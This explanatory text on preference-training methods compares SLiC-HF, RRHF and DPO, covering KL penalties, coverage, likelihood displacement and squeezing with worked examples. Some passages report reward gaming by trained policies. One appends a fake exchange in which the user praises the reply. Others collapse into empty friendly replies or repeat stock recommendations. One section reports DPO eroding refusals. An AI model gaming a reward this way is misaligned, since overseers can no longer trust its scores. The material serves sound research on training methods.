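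### SLiC-HF and the choice of cross-entropy

SLiC-HF replaces similarity to a target with human preference. Zhao and colleagues used the Reddit posts and the 64,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Their policy was a 770-million-parameter T5, an open model from Google. They trained an 11-billion-parameter ranking model on the comparisons to pick the better of two summaries of a post. Its choice matched the human one 73% of the time.

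In the main version of the method, the supervised model writes eight summaries of each post and the ranking model runs a knockout tournament between them. Each of the seven matches provides a winner and a loser for the loss

L = max(0, δ − log π(y_better|x) + log π(y_worse|x)) − λ log π(y_target|x)

In SLiC-HF the margin δ is 1, so the ranking loss falls to zero once the preferred output is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. SLiC requires a ratio of about 22,000. The last term in SLiC-HF's loss, cross-entropy on a target text, is the only explicit restraint on the model.

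Zhao and colleagues chose cross-entropy partly because it is simple and doesn't need a second copy of the supervised model's weights. They liken its effect to that of the KL term in RLHF and cite the SLiC experiment as evidence that KL performs similarly. But that experiment compared cross-entropy only with SLiC's own KL term, which is computed along the target. It didn't include a penalty on the policy's samples, so it can't show that cross-entropy can replace the RLHF penalty.

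They tried two kinds of target. One was the human-written summary from the supervised training data, and the other was the best of the eight sampled summaries. They also tried a reward model that scores summaries one at a time, in place of the ranking model, and a direct version that trains on the human comparisons themselves. Win rate is the share of summaries that the ranking model preferred to the human-written ones:

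| Source of training pairs | Cross-entropy target | Win rate (%) | Average words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | 44.96 | 23.57 | 35.10 |
| Samples, ranking model | Human-written | 86.21 | 37.96 | 34.49 |
| Samples, ranking model | Best sample | 85.51 | 37.50 | 34.69 |
| Samples, reward model | Human-written | 82.42 | 38.44 | 33.87 |
| Samples, reward model | Best sample | 83.52 | 38.58 | 34.07 |
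| Human comparisons | Human-written | 82.92 | 41.03 | 33.76 |

The choice of target made little difference. ROUGE-1, which measures how close the policy's output is to the human-written summaries, was slightly lower when cross-entropy used those summaries as targets than when it used sampled ones, although training on them might have been expected to raise it. The cross-entropy term may have had only a weak influence on the final policy, but this is hard to judge because Zhao and colleagues don't give the value of λ.

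When the target is the best sample, the cross-entropy term also moves the policy away from its starting point. By the formula for best-of-n sampling, a policy that always produced the best of eight samples would have a KL divergence of log 8 − 7/8 = 1.2 nats from the distribution the samples came from. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the best samples with cross-entropy alone, the win rate rose from 44.96% to 65.43%, so in this version the "regularisation" term can itself produce a large part of the improvement. The same applies to RRHF, whose cross-entropy term also uses the highest-scoring response.

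With the ranking loss added, the win rate reached 85.51%. Zhao and colleagues don't report results for the ranking loss without cross-entropy for any version of SLiC-HF. Their results therefore show that calibration on human preferences can work with a cross-entropy term, but not whether the term is necessary. The only direct test of removing it is in the SLiC paper, which used a different ranking and much larger margins.

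The same ranking model chose the training pairs and measured the win rates, so some of the gain could be overoptimisation, but human judgements suggest that most of it was real. Crowd workers compared four summaries for each of 100 posts. They chose SLiC-HF's as the best 73% of the time, the human-written summary 13% of the time and the supervised model's 5% of the time. They also judged 96.6% of SLiC-HF's summaries to be factually consistent with the post, compared with 94.9% of the supervised model's.

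SLiC-HF also did well against summaries from the PPO model of Stiennon and colleagues, which was trained with a KL penalty. People preferred SLiC-HF in 66% of comparisons when it used the ranking model and in 56% when it used the reward model, though the 56% result wasn't statistically significant. SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, and among summaries of similar length the two methods were about equal. A cross-entropy term was therefore enough to match penalised PPO on this task. The comparison is weaker evidence about the two restraints themselves, since PPO trained a 6-billion-parameter model with a different architecture and used a smaller reward model.

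### Why the summaries grew longer

Length is the clearest sign of drift in these experiments. The supervised model's summaries averaged 23.57 words and the human-written ones 27.11, but every SLiC-HF model averaged more than 36. Even when trained with cross-entropy on the human-written summaries, the policy wrote summaries about 60% longer than the supervised model's. PPO's summaries grew too, by about a third, from 24.6 words to 33.0.

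The pressure toward longer summaries probably comes from the preference data. Stiennon and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same comparisons favoured longer summaries. When Zhao and colleagues sampled 64 summaries per post instead of 8, the average length rose from 37.96 to 40.53 words, but the win rate, as judged by the ranking model, barely changed, from 86.21% to 86.41%.

Cross-entropy is poorly suited to preventing this. A summary ends when the model produces an end-of-text token, and the cross-entropy term raises that token's probability only after the last word of the target. It doesn't directly affect whether the policy stops partway through a summary of its own. A penalty on the policy's samples would apply wherever the supervised model would have stopped and the policy continued.

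In the direct version of SLiC-HF, output length never stabilized, while the versions trained on the supervised model's own samples converged reliably. All of these versions had a cross-entropy term, so the term can't explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause is that the direct version trained on text written by other models. This explanation fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that policies drift further when they train on external responses.

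This comparison isn't a clean test, though. The direct version learned from 64,000 pairs labelled by people, while the sampled version learned from up to seven pairs for each of more than 100,000 posts, all labelled by one ranking model. More pairs and more consistent labels could both have made training steadier.

The direct version's summaries eventually grew longer than the 41.03 words in the table, which come from a checkpoint that the ranking model selected before the summaries had grown too long. With that checkpoint, the direct version came close to the others, at 82.92%. Early stopping therefore limited summary length when cross-entropy had failed to, but it relied on a ranking model, which the direct version was supposed to make unnecessary.

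## Does training on fixed samples make the penalty unnecessary?

SLiC-HF has a substitute for the KL penalty, but Yuan and colleagues argue that RRHF can leave the penalty out because it collects all its responses before training starts. If this argument holds, any calibration method that trains on fixed samples can drop the penalty without replacing it.

### The RRHF loss

In the main version of RRHF, each prompt has six responses. The starting model writes four, and the other two come from a dataset of human comparisons. A reward model scores all six. The policy scores them too, by their average log-probability per token:

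p_i = (1/|y_i|) Σ_t log π(y_{i,t} | x, y_{i,<t})

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. If r_i is the reward model's score and y_best is the response with the highest one, the loss is

L = Σ_{r_i < r_j} max(0, p_i − p_j) − Σ_t log π(y_{best,t} | x, y_{best,<t})

The first part of RRHF's loss is a ranking loss with no margin, so it reaches zero as soon as the policy puts the six responses in the right order. The second part is the cross-entropy term, so the policy is still constrained.

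As printed, the formula gives the cross-entropy much more weight, because it sums over tokens while the ranking loss uses averages. If the best response has 100 tokens and its average log-probability rises by 0.01, the cross-entropy falls by 1 and the ranking loss by at most 0.05. Yuan and colleagues got worse results in preliminary tests when they multiplied the ranking loss by 10 or by 100. Still, in one comparison, training with the ranking loss raised the average reward from −1.18 to −1.03, while cross-entropy alone raised it only to −1.14.

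### Why the penalty drops out

RLHF subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each response. When RRHF collects and scores its responses, the policy is still the reference model, so this log-ratio is zero for every response, whoever wrote it. Subtracting zero doesn't change the ranking, which explains why RRHF has no penalty term.

After the first update, however, the two models differ and the KL divergence is positive. Recomputing the log-ratios on the fixed responses during training wouldn't restore the penalty. For responses sampled from the reference model, their average is

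E_{π_ref}[ log(π/π_ref) ] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

which is never positive. Subtracting β times this average from the reward would give the policy a bonus for moving away. In the first worked example, where half of the policy's probability moved to a response that the reference model almost never gives, the bonus would be 0.64β, while the true RLHF penalty would be 1.61β.

The RLHF penalty is therefore awkward to compute from fixed samples, but this doesn't limit how far later updates can move the policy. The argument also applies only to the first set of samples, because once the trained policy generates a second set, the log-ratios between that policy and the original model are no longer zero.

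### What happened when the samples were refreshed

Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. They compared fixed samples with two ways of refreshing them. In the first, the policy trained for three epochs (about 3,600 steps) and then generated responses for the next round. In the second, it generated new responses every 32 steps.

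| Training | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | −1.18 | 14.34 |
| PPO | −1.03 | 13.84 |
| RRHF, fixed samples | −1.02 | 14.75 |
| RRHF, second round | −0.96 | 14.31 |
| RRHF, third round | −0.94 | 14.51 |
| RRHF, refreshed every 32 steps | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| RRHF, refreshed every 32 steps, KL coefficient 0.01 | −0.86 | 19.76 |

With frequently refreshed samples and no penalty, the reward rose far above the −1.24 that the dataset's human-preferred responses received, but the policy wrote friendly, empty replies. Online sampling often keeps reinforcement learning close to its starting model when a program checks the answers, but with the learned reward used here, it led to collapse.

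A small KL penalty prevented the collapse and gave a higher reward than fixed samples or PPO. Yuan and colleagues call this result satisfactory, but they preferred fixed samples, partly because the penalty requires a reference model and another coefficient to tune.

Training was probably less stable over the three rounds than the results suggest. Yuan and colleagues report that policies trained with online sampling learned to add an extra exchange, in which the assistant asked whether its reply was harmless and helpful and the user agreed enthusiastically. They cut each test response off after the first turn to exclude this exchange from the score. The best training responses had average rewards of −0.95, −0.77 and −0.65 in the three rounds, and Yuan and colleagues say that the trained policies scored close to these figures when their responses were not cut. By the third round, some of the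 raw gain in reward had probably come from text that they removed before scoring. They also warn that iterated sampling can lead to overoptimisation. Part of the improvement was real, though, since human judges preferred the second-round model to the first-round model in 10 of 100 comparisons and rated the other 90 as ties.

This evidence comes from one small model, and the same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the results. It matched human choices only 68.49% of the time on test data. Perplexity under GPT-2 is a weak check, as a second experiment by Yuan and colleagues shows. They trained a model to complete film reviews in a positive tone. With samples refreshed every 128 steps and no penalty, the reward reached 0.990, compared with 0.861 for fixed samples and 0.635 for refreshed samples with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Perplexity was about 32 in all three cases, but the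 policy trained on refreshed samples without a penalty had learned to recommend the film in the same words regardless of the earlier text in the review.

Fixed samples did not guarantee low perplexity either. When Yuan and colleagues started from LLaMA, which had not been trained on instructions, RRHF on fixed samples raised perplexity from 20.78 to 67.12, higher than in the collapsed Alpaca run. These samples came from diverse beam search, which forces the candidates to differ. With fixed samples from ordinary beam search, perplexity was 17.03, so the choice of samples mattered a great deal.

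### What fixed samples prevent

Yuan and colleagues describe RRHF as a "best-of-n learner" because the trained model's reward is close to that of the best response in each training set. This helps explain why fixed samples limit exploitation. Suppose the supervised model makes a certain error once in 1,000 responses, and the reward model scores responses with this error above all others. With four samples per prompt, the error appears for 0.4% of prompts. A policy that learned to reproduce the best sample would make the error 0.4% of the time, however long it trained on the same data.

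If the policy then generates the next set of samples, the error appears more often, and the best-of-four choice favours it again:

| Rounds of sampling | Frequency of the error (%) | KL from the supervised model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 22.6 | 4.55 |
| 6 | 98.3 | 7.32 |

Six rounds are equivalent to taking the best of 4⁶, or 4,096, original samples. Fixed samples prevent this compounding. They also prevent training from rewarding errors that the supervised model would almost never make, because the reward model scores only responses in the original set.

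The calculation assumes that the policy only imitates the best samples. A ranking loss can move the policy further than imitation would, and a network may apply what it learned from one prompt to many others. The first round also doesn't filter out errors that are already common in the samples.

### What fixed samples leave uncontrolled

A ranking loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the data, so it does not directly constrain the probabilities of any others. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove this for direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO is closely related to calibration and also trains on ranked pairs, but it measures each response's log-probability relative to the reference model's.

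Suppose a policy minimises the DPO loss and gives a good response a probability of 0.6 and a bad one 0.2. Halving both leaves their ratio at 3 to 1, so the loss is unchanged. The freed 0.4 of probability can go to any responses outside the data, including gibberish. SLiC's ranking loss has the same property, and so does RRHF's when the responses are equally long. A cross-entropy loss on the good response discourages the change, since halving that response's probability raises the loss by log 2, or about 0.69. But the increase is the same whether the freed probability goes to a good paraphrase or to gibberish.

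The loss does not favour gibberish either. But all responses share the model's parameters, so training also changes the probabilities of responses that aren't in the dataset. Kim, Bai and colleagues took a single gradient step on one pair of responses and found that the probability of unrelated responses hardly changed, while a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more probable. Training on a limited dataset can therefore improve behaviour in general, but it can also spread mistakes to responses that nobody has scored.

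### How much the data must cover

In *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), this gap becomes a condition on the data. The analysis assumes that the fixed responses come from the reference model. Global coverage means that there is a constant C such that

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every prompt, every response and every possible policy π. One possible policy always gives the response y, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires the same inequality, with a constant C_K, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most K. C_K is never larger than C and can be much smaller.

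The constant matters because both methods fit rewards accurately only on average over the reference model's responses. A policy that makes a response 100 times more common can multiply the effect of an error on that response by 100. Song and colleagues prove that the loss of performance from these errors is at most proportional to C for DPO, but only to C_K for online RLHF with a KL penalty. They also show that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage.

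The KL penalty makes the weaker condition sufficient because it limits how far the best policy can move. The reference model has a penalty of zero, so the optimal policy must do at least as well as it does. If rewards lie between −R and R, the optimal policy can gain at most 2R in reward over the reference model, and so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

The proof that DPO can fail uses three responses, which we can illustrate with numbers. Suppose that the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C. The true rewards of A and B are both zero, and β is 0.1:

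| Response | Reference model | Policy | Reward implied by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.452 | −0.01 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.452 | −0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.095 | – |

DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the policy's implied reward. For A and B, this is wrong by only 0.01, and the difference between them is exactly right, so the fixed data give no reason to change the policy. But the policy produces C nearly 10% of the time, and its KL from the reference model, which never produces C, is infinite. If the reference model produced C one time in a million, the KL would be about 1 nat. With that reference model, even if the reward model mistakenly gave C a score of 0.5, the penalised optimum in online RLHF would raise C's probability only to about 0.00015.

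These are worst-case results. A reference model can't give every response a useful minimum probability, because there are far too many possible responses, even at 50 tokens. DPO's success in practice must therefore depend on how neural networks generalise. Local coverage can be weak too. Song and colleagues note that a policy with a KL of K can make a response exp(K/π(y|x)) times more probable. If the KL is 1 nat and the policy gives a response 10% of the time, that factor could be about 22,000. Their proofs cover DPO and a related method, IPO. They expect other offline methods that train on ranked pairs to have the same weakness, but they did not analyse a calibration loss with cross-entropy.

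### How far a policy moves on fixed data

Song and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the supervised model, which the main calibration papers did not report. They trained one model with DPO on the fixed comparisons of Reddit summaries, and another with HyPO, a version of DPO that adds a KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. These responses need no human labels or reward scores.

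| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the smaller DPO model had moved at least 0.85 nats per token from the reference model. It moved this far even though the responses were fixed, training passed over them only once, LoRA restricted the weight changes, and the DPO loss included the reference model. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs, HyPO also limited further drift better than DPO.

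The additional penalty improved the win rate judged by GPT-4 and reduced the distance. In a separate test with Llama 3 8B, a general chat model, DPO lowered the score on a conversation benchmark from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. For DPO at least, training on fixed samples did not make a penalty on the policy's own responses unnecessary.

The evidence is less direct for RRHF, which includes a cross-entropy loss on the best response and often trains on the model's own samples. The Reddit comparisons were between summaries written by other models. The direct version of SLiC-HF also trained on such comparisons, and its summaries kept growing longer. Song and colleagues did not test whether DPO would move the model less if the supervised model had written the pairs.

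### Training in several rounds

Fixed samples limit exploitation, but they also limit what the policy can learn. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO that collects new responses from the latest policy in each round. Good responses that were rare under the supervised model become more common as training proceeds, so later samples contain more information about them. In a simplified model, the number of comparisons that offline training needs to reach an error of ε grows with C/ε², where C depends on coverage. With online sampling, the number grows with C log(1/ε) plus a term that doesn't depend on coverage. At an error of 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and log(1/ε) is about 4.6.

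This analysis assumes the preference labels are right and keeps the original supervised model as the reference in every round. Kim, Yun and colleagues object to using the previous round's policy instead, because the penalty then weakens with every round and the policy eventually collapses onto the top-scoring response.

They tested this on Llama 3 8B with REBEL, an algorithm that fits the policy to differences in reward and uses the previous policy as its reference. Their corrected version subtracts a multiple of log(π_k/π_ref) from the reward, where π_k is the latest policy and π_ref is the original model. This restores part of the penalty for how far the policy has already moved from the original model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The original model scored 32.0%, and three epochs of DPO on fixed samples raised this to 41.3%.

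| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, original reference | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| REBEL, previous policy as reference | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with corrected reward | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

REBEL declined after the third round, as predicted, while the corrected version continued to improve. But the best results of the two versions differ by only 0.3 percentage points, and Kim, Yun and colleagues give no measure of random variation for this experiment.

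Kim, Bai and colleagues recommend the opposite, updating the reference model in every round. They want to reach good responses that the original model rarely produces, and they assume that the preferences come from a perfect reward function. Updating the reference model is riskier when the preferences come from a flawed reward model, because each round then lets the policy move further towards the same errors.

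Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model can correct some of these errors, but a policy that has already collapsed may not recover. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter policy, with a much larger reward model in place of human judges. They trained a new proxy reward model in each round and set β to only 0.0001. In the first round, the true score turned negative once the KL passed about 200 nats.

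The most reliable approach was to restart the policy from the supervised model in every round and train each reward model on all the preferences collected so far. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive at high KL, though most methods gained little after the third round and some overoptimisation remained. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, its distance from the supervised model accumulated. After it had overoptimised in the second round, its average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Restarting itself constrains the policy because it undoes the movement away from the supervised model in earlier rounds, while the preferences from those rounds are still used to train the reward model.

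More recent ranking methods also keep some connection to the starting model. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphDPO, which samples eight responses per prompt from the current policy and ranks them by correctness. Its loss contains a frozen reference model and can include a verified solution as an extra target, much as calibration methods use cross-entropy on a good response. It also adds a KL term on the policy's own samples, with a coefficient that falls to zero by the end of training. Without the verified solutions, GraphDPO solved 92.4% of problems on a school mathematics benchmark using Qwen models with 4 billion parameters, compared with 91.3% for the best other method.

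The KL term may not have contributed to this result. The printed formula adds the plain log-ratio to the loss. If the code differentiates this directly, the gradient averages to almost zero, for the reason Zhang and Ba give, so the term provides little restraint. HyPO avoids the problem by treating the log-ratio as a fixed weight on the gradient of log π, which gives the correct KL gradient. GraphDPO may therefore have depended mainly on the reference model inside its ranking loss.

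## Can a calibration loss pull the model away on its own?

Without its regularisation term, a calibration method like SLiC trains on the ranking loss alone. That loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the better and worse responses, so it constrains the ratio of their probabilities but not how large either one is.

Suppose that the supervised model gives the better response a probability of 0.30, the worse one 0.20 and all other responses 0.50 between them, and that δ is 1. The gap starts at log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, so the loss is 1 − 0.41 = 0.59. It falls to zero once the better response is e (about 2.72) times as probable as the worse one. Very different policies meet that condition:

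| | Better | Worse | All else | Ranking loss | KL from supervised model (nats) | Cross-entropy on better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Near policy | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Far policy | 0.0272 | 0.0100 | 0.9628 | 0 | 0.54 | 3.60 |

The far policy writes the preferred response only an eleventh as often as the supervised model did, but its ranking loss is still zero. The figure of 0.54 nats assumes that the other responses kept their relative proportions. If all 0.9628 of their probability went to a single response that the supervised model writes one time in a million, the KL would be about 13 nats and the ranking loss would not change.

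A cross-entropy term on the better response is clearly lower for the near policy. But a policy that always gives the better response minimises the term, and that policy is 1.20 nats from the supervised model, further than the far policy in the table.

### Which solution training finds

Gradient descent starts at the supervised model and stops when the loss reaches zero, so it may never go near the far policy. If every response had its own logit, the ranking loss would raise the better response's logit and lower the worse one's at the same rate. The other logits would not change, because the normalising constant cancels out of the gap. Training would stop after each of the two logits had moved by 0.30, with probabilities of 0.384, 0.141 and 0.475. That policy is 0.02 nats from the start, so in this idealised case the ranking loss alone keeps the policy close to the supervised model.

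A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each response. At the opposite extreme, imagine a model with three possible answers, "No", "Never" and "Yes", and a single parameter that represents agreement. Raising it by one unit changes their logits by −1, −2 and +1. If we train this model to prefer "No" to "Never", it can widen the gap only by becoming more agreeable:

| Parameters | Loss | No (better) | Never (worse) | Yes | KL (nats) |
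|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0 |
| One per answer | Ranking | 0.384 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.02 |
| One shared | Ranking | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.800 | 0.20 |
| One shared | Ranking + cross-entropy on "No", λ = 1 | 0.266 | 0.156 | 0.578 | 0.01 |

With one shared parameter, the ranking loss still reaches zero, but the probability of "No" halves and that of "Yes" rises to 0.80. Adding cross-entropy keeps "No" near its original probability, but the gap between "No" and "Never" then stops at 0.54, about half the margin, because a single parameter can't both preserve the probability of "No" and widen the gap. Real networks have billions of parameters and fall between these extremes.

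### Hinge and logistic losses

SLiC's ranking loss is a hinge: it pushes with constant strength until the gap reaches δ and then stops. DPO uses a logistic loss. Leaving out its coefficient and reference model, this is log(1 + exp(−gap)), which pushes with strength

1 / (1 + exp(gap))

The strength of the push is 0.50 when the gap is 0, 0.27 when it is 1 and 0.007 when it is 5. It never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap, though more and more slowly. In the model with one shared parameter, the probability of "No" would be about 0.00006 at a gap of 5, compared with 0.146 when a hinge stops at 1. DPO's coefficient β makes the push fade even later. At β = 0.1, the push from a pair still has 54% of its initial strength after the gap has grown by 10.

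How much a hinge helps depends on its margin. SLiC-HF used a margin of 1, but SLiC used 10, and a gap of 10 would leave "No" with a probability of about 3 in a billion in the same example.

Even after the gap between a pair's two responses reaches the margin, their probabilities can still change. The pair no longer contributes a gradient, but training on other pairs keeps changing the parameters it depends on. If those updates make both responses less probable by the same factor, the loss doesn't push them back up. This drift could explain why BRIO's model could still score summaries but no longer write them after training on the ranking loss alone.

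### Preferred responses that become less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. It occurs when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even though training lowers the loss. They call it benign if the probability shifts to responses that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

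Their theory covers any loss that is a convex function of the gap and decreases as the gap starts to widen. That includes DPO and, with a minor adjustment for the corner of the hinge, SLiC's ranking loss. Nearly all the evidence on displacement, including their experiments, comes from DPO or the related method IPO. It shows that displacement can happen with a loss of this kind, but not how often it happens with SLiC.

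The simplest experiment resembles the example with "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues took statements from a dataset called Persona, which ask a model whether it agrees, and fine-tuned three models to give one-word answers. They then trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, with one preferred word and one rejected word. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

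| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

The size of a fall in probability is a poor guide to the damage. In the last row, the fall from 0.99 to 0.03 was harmless because the probability went to other forms of "yes", such as a lower-case version. The smaller falls in the two rows above were worse because some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning.

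Earlier research attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to many training examples or many tokens per response, or to the supervised training beforehand. Razin and colleagues found it with one training example and one-token responses, and in models that had skipped the supervised stage, so none of these conditions is necessary.

### Why similar pairs are risky

A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of the token's vector and the hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far. If w₊ and w₋ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, training on the pair moves the hidden state in the direction w₊ − w₋. The logit of any other token, with vector w, then changes in proportion to the inner product of w with w₊ − w₋.

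If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common, and the remainder may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning. In the one-parameter example, "No" minus "Never" is −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. Let H₊ be the sum of the hidden states along the preferred response and H₋ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

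CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

The derivation of the CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) score assumes that training can adjust each hidden state freely. It also sets some coefficients to 1, though the researchers found only that they were mostly positive, so the score needed testing. They ranked the pairs in the public preference dataset UltraFeedback by CHES score, selected five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, though in the lowest-scoring groups it rose.

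Pal and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive in 2024, had suggested treating pairs that differ by only a few edits as a simpler warning sign. In Razin and colleagues' tests, edit distance did not predict displacement. The preferred responses became more probable in almost all the groups formed by edit distance.

Their most serious result concerns safety training. They had two chat models each write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and used a judge model to mark refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. A separate reward model chose between the responses in those pairs. DPO training on all the pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell by similar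 amounts on test prompts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

These pairs came from the models' own samples, as they do in the main version of SLiC-HF. Training a policy on its own samples may keep it closer to its starting point in other respects, but it did not prevent displacement here. Sampling from the model may have contributed to the displacement by producing pairs of near-identical refusals.

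SLiC has a similar weakness in principle, because its candidates come from beam search, which tends to produce near-copies. But in runs with regularisation, Zhao and colleagues got a larger average improvement from ordinary beam search (3.70%) than from a version that forces the candidates to differ (3.26%). SLiC also improved summaries without the regularisation term, so any displacement there was probably mild or benign. When most of the alternatives are other reasonable summaries of the same article, lost probability can move to fewer bad outputs than when the alternative to a refusal is compliance.

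### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of a response that is already unlikely can cause another kind of damage, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. When gradient descent lowers a token's log-probability, it raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most probable token therefore gains the most, and the others can lose probability even though the data doesn't involve them.

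The table shows one large step (a step size of 1 on the logits) from the same starting point, first pushing down an unlikely token and then, separately, pushing down a likely one:

| Token | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Token D had a probability of only 0.01, so most of A's 0.09 gain came from B and C. Pushing down A, by contrast, raises the probabilities of all the other tokens.

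The earlier example with a logit for each response shows no squeezing, because the upward push on the better response and the downward push on the worse one have opposite effects on the other logits, which cancel exactly. They are sure to cancel only while both pushes apply to the same next-token distribution. Once two responses differ by a word, the model predicts the rest of each from different preceding text, and the effects no longer cancel exactly.

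Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they repeatedly measured the probability of many other responses, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected ones. During DPO, the preferred response, the rejected response and all the paraphrases became less probable, while the gap between the preferred and rejected responses kept growing, as the loss requires.

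Ren and Sutherland looked for where the probability had gone by recording the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. Supervised training had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses more slowly, from −130 to −90. DPO was concentrating probability on tokens that were already the most likely, which they think could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

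Squeezing is worst when the rejected response is improbable, which is common when other models or people wrote the data. Ren and Sutherland therefore trained the model on both the rejected and the preferred responses during the supervised stage, so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable when DPO began. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against one with ordinary supervised training, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude.

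They also point out that SLiC pushes two responses apart only while the gap between their log-probabilities is below δ. A rejected response that is already far less probable than the preferred one gets no push, so the hinge avoids some of the cases that cause squeezing. But if both responses are improbable, the gap can be small enough that the loss still pushes the rejected one down. This is likely to happen in the direct version of SLiC-HF, which trains on summaries that other models wrote.

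### Later work on the cause

Later research has mostly refined these explanations, still with DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that DPO also sharply lowers the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses on test data, so displacement isn't confined to the training pairs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. The logistic loss shrinks the gradient on these pairs, but often by too little. This supports using a hinge loss, which would reduce the gradient to zero.

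*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that squeezing occurs because downward pushes amplify errors in directions where the loss curves steeply. It changes the optimiser to favour flatter regions, without changing the loss. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's framework to GRPO and derives a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update.

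Displacement can be avoided, although *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that DPO must make preferred responses less likely. The argument is that the average log-ratio between the trained and reference models is minus a KL divergence and so can't be positive. That is true of an average over *all* responses from the reference model, but preferred responses are only some of them, and their average can rise while the overall average falls. In the example with a logit for each response, the overall average falls by 0.02 while the better response's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.384. Preferred responses also became more probable in Razin and colleagues' low-scoring groups, which shows that the same can happen in a real language model.

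### Adding a likelihood term

The most common repair is to put back the term that the ranking loss lacks. Lambert gives the version that Pang and colleagues used in 2024 to train models to reason:

L = L_DPO + α L_NLL

Here L_NLL is cross-entropy on the preferred response and α is its weight. The added term keeps the preferred response probable in absolute terms as well as relative to the rejected one. The calibration methods SLiC-HF and RRHF had already combined a ranking loss with cross-entropy in this way before DPO's users did.

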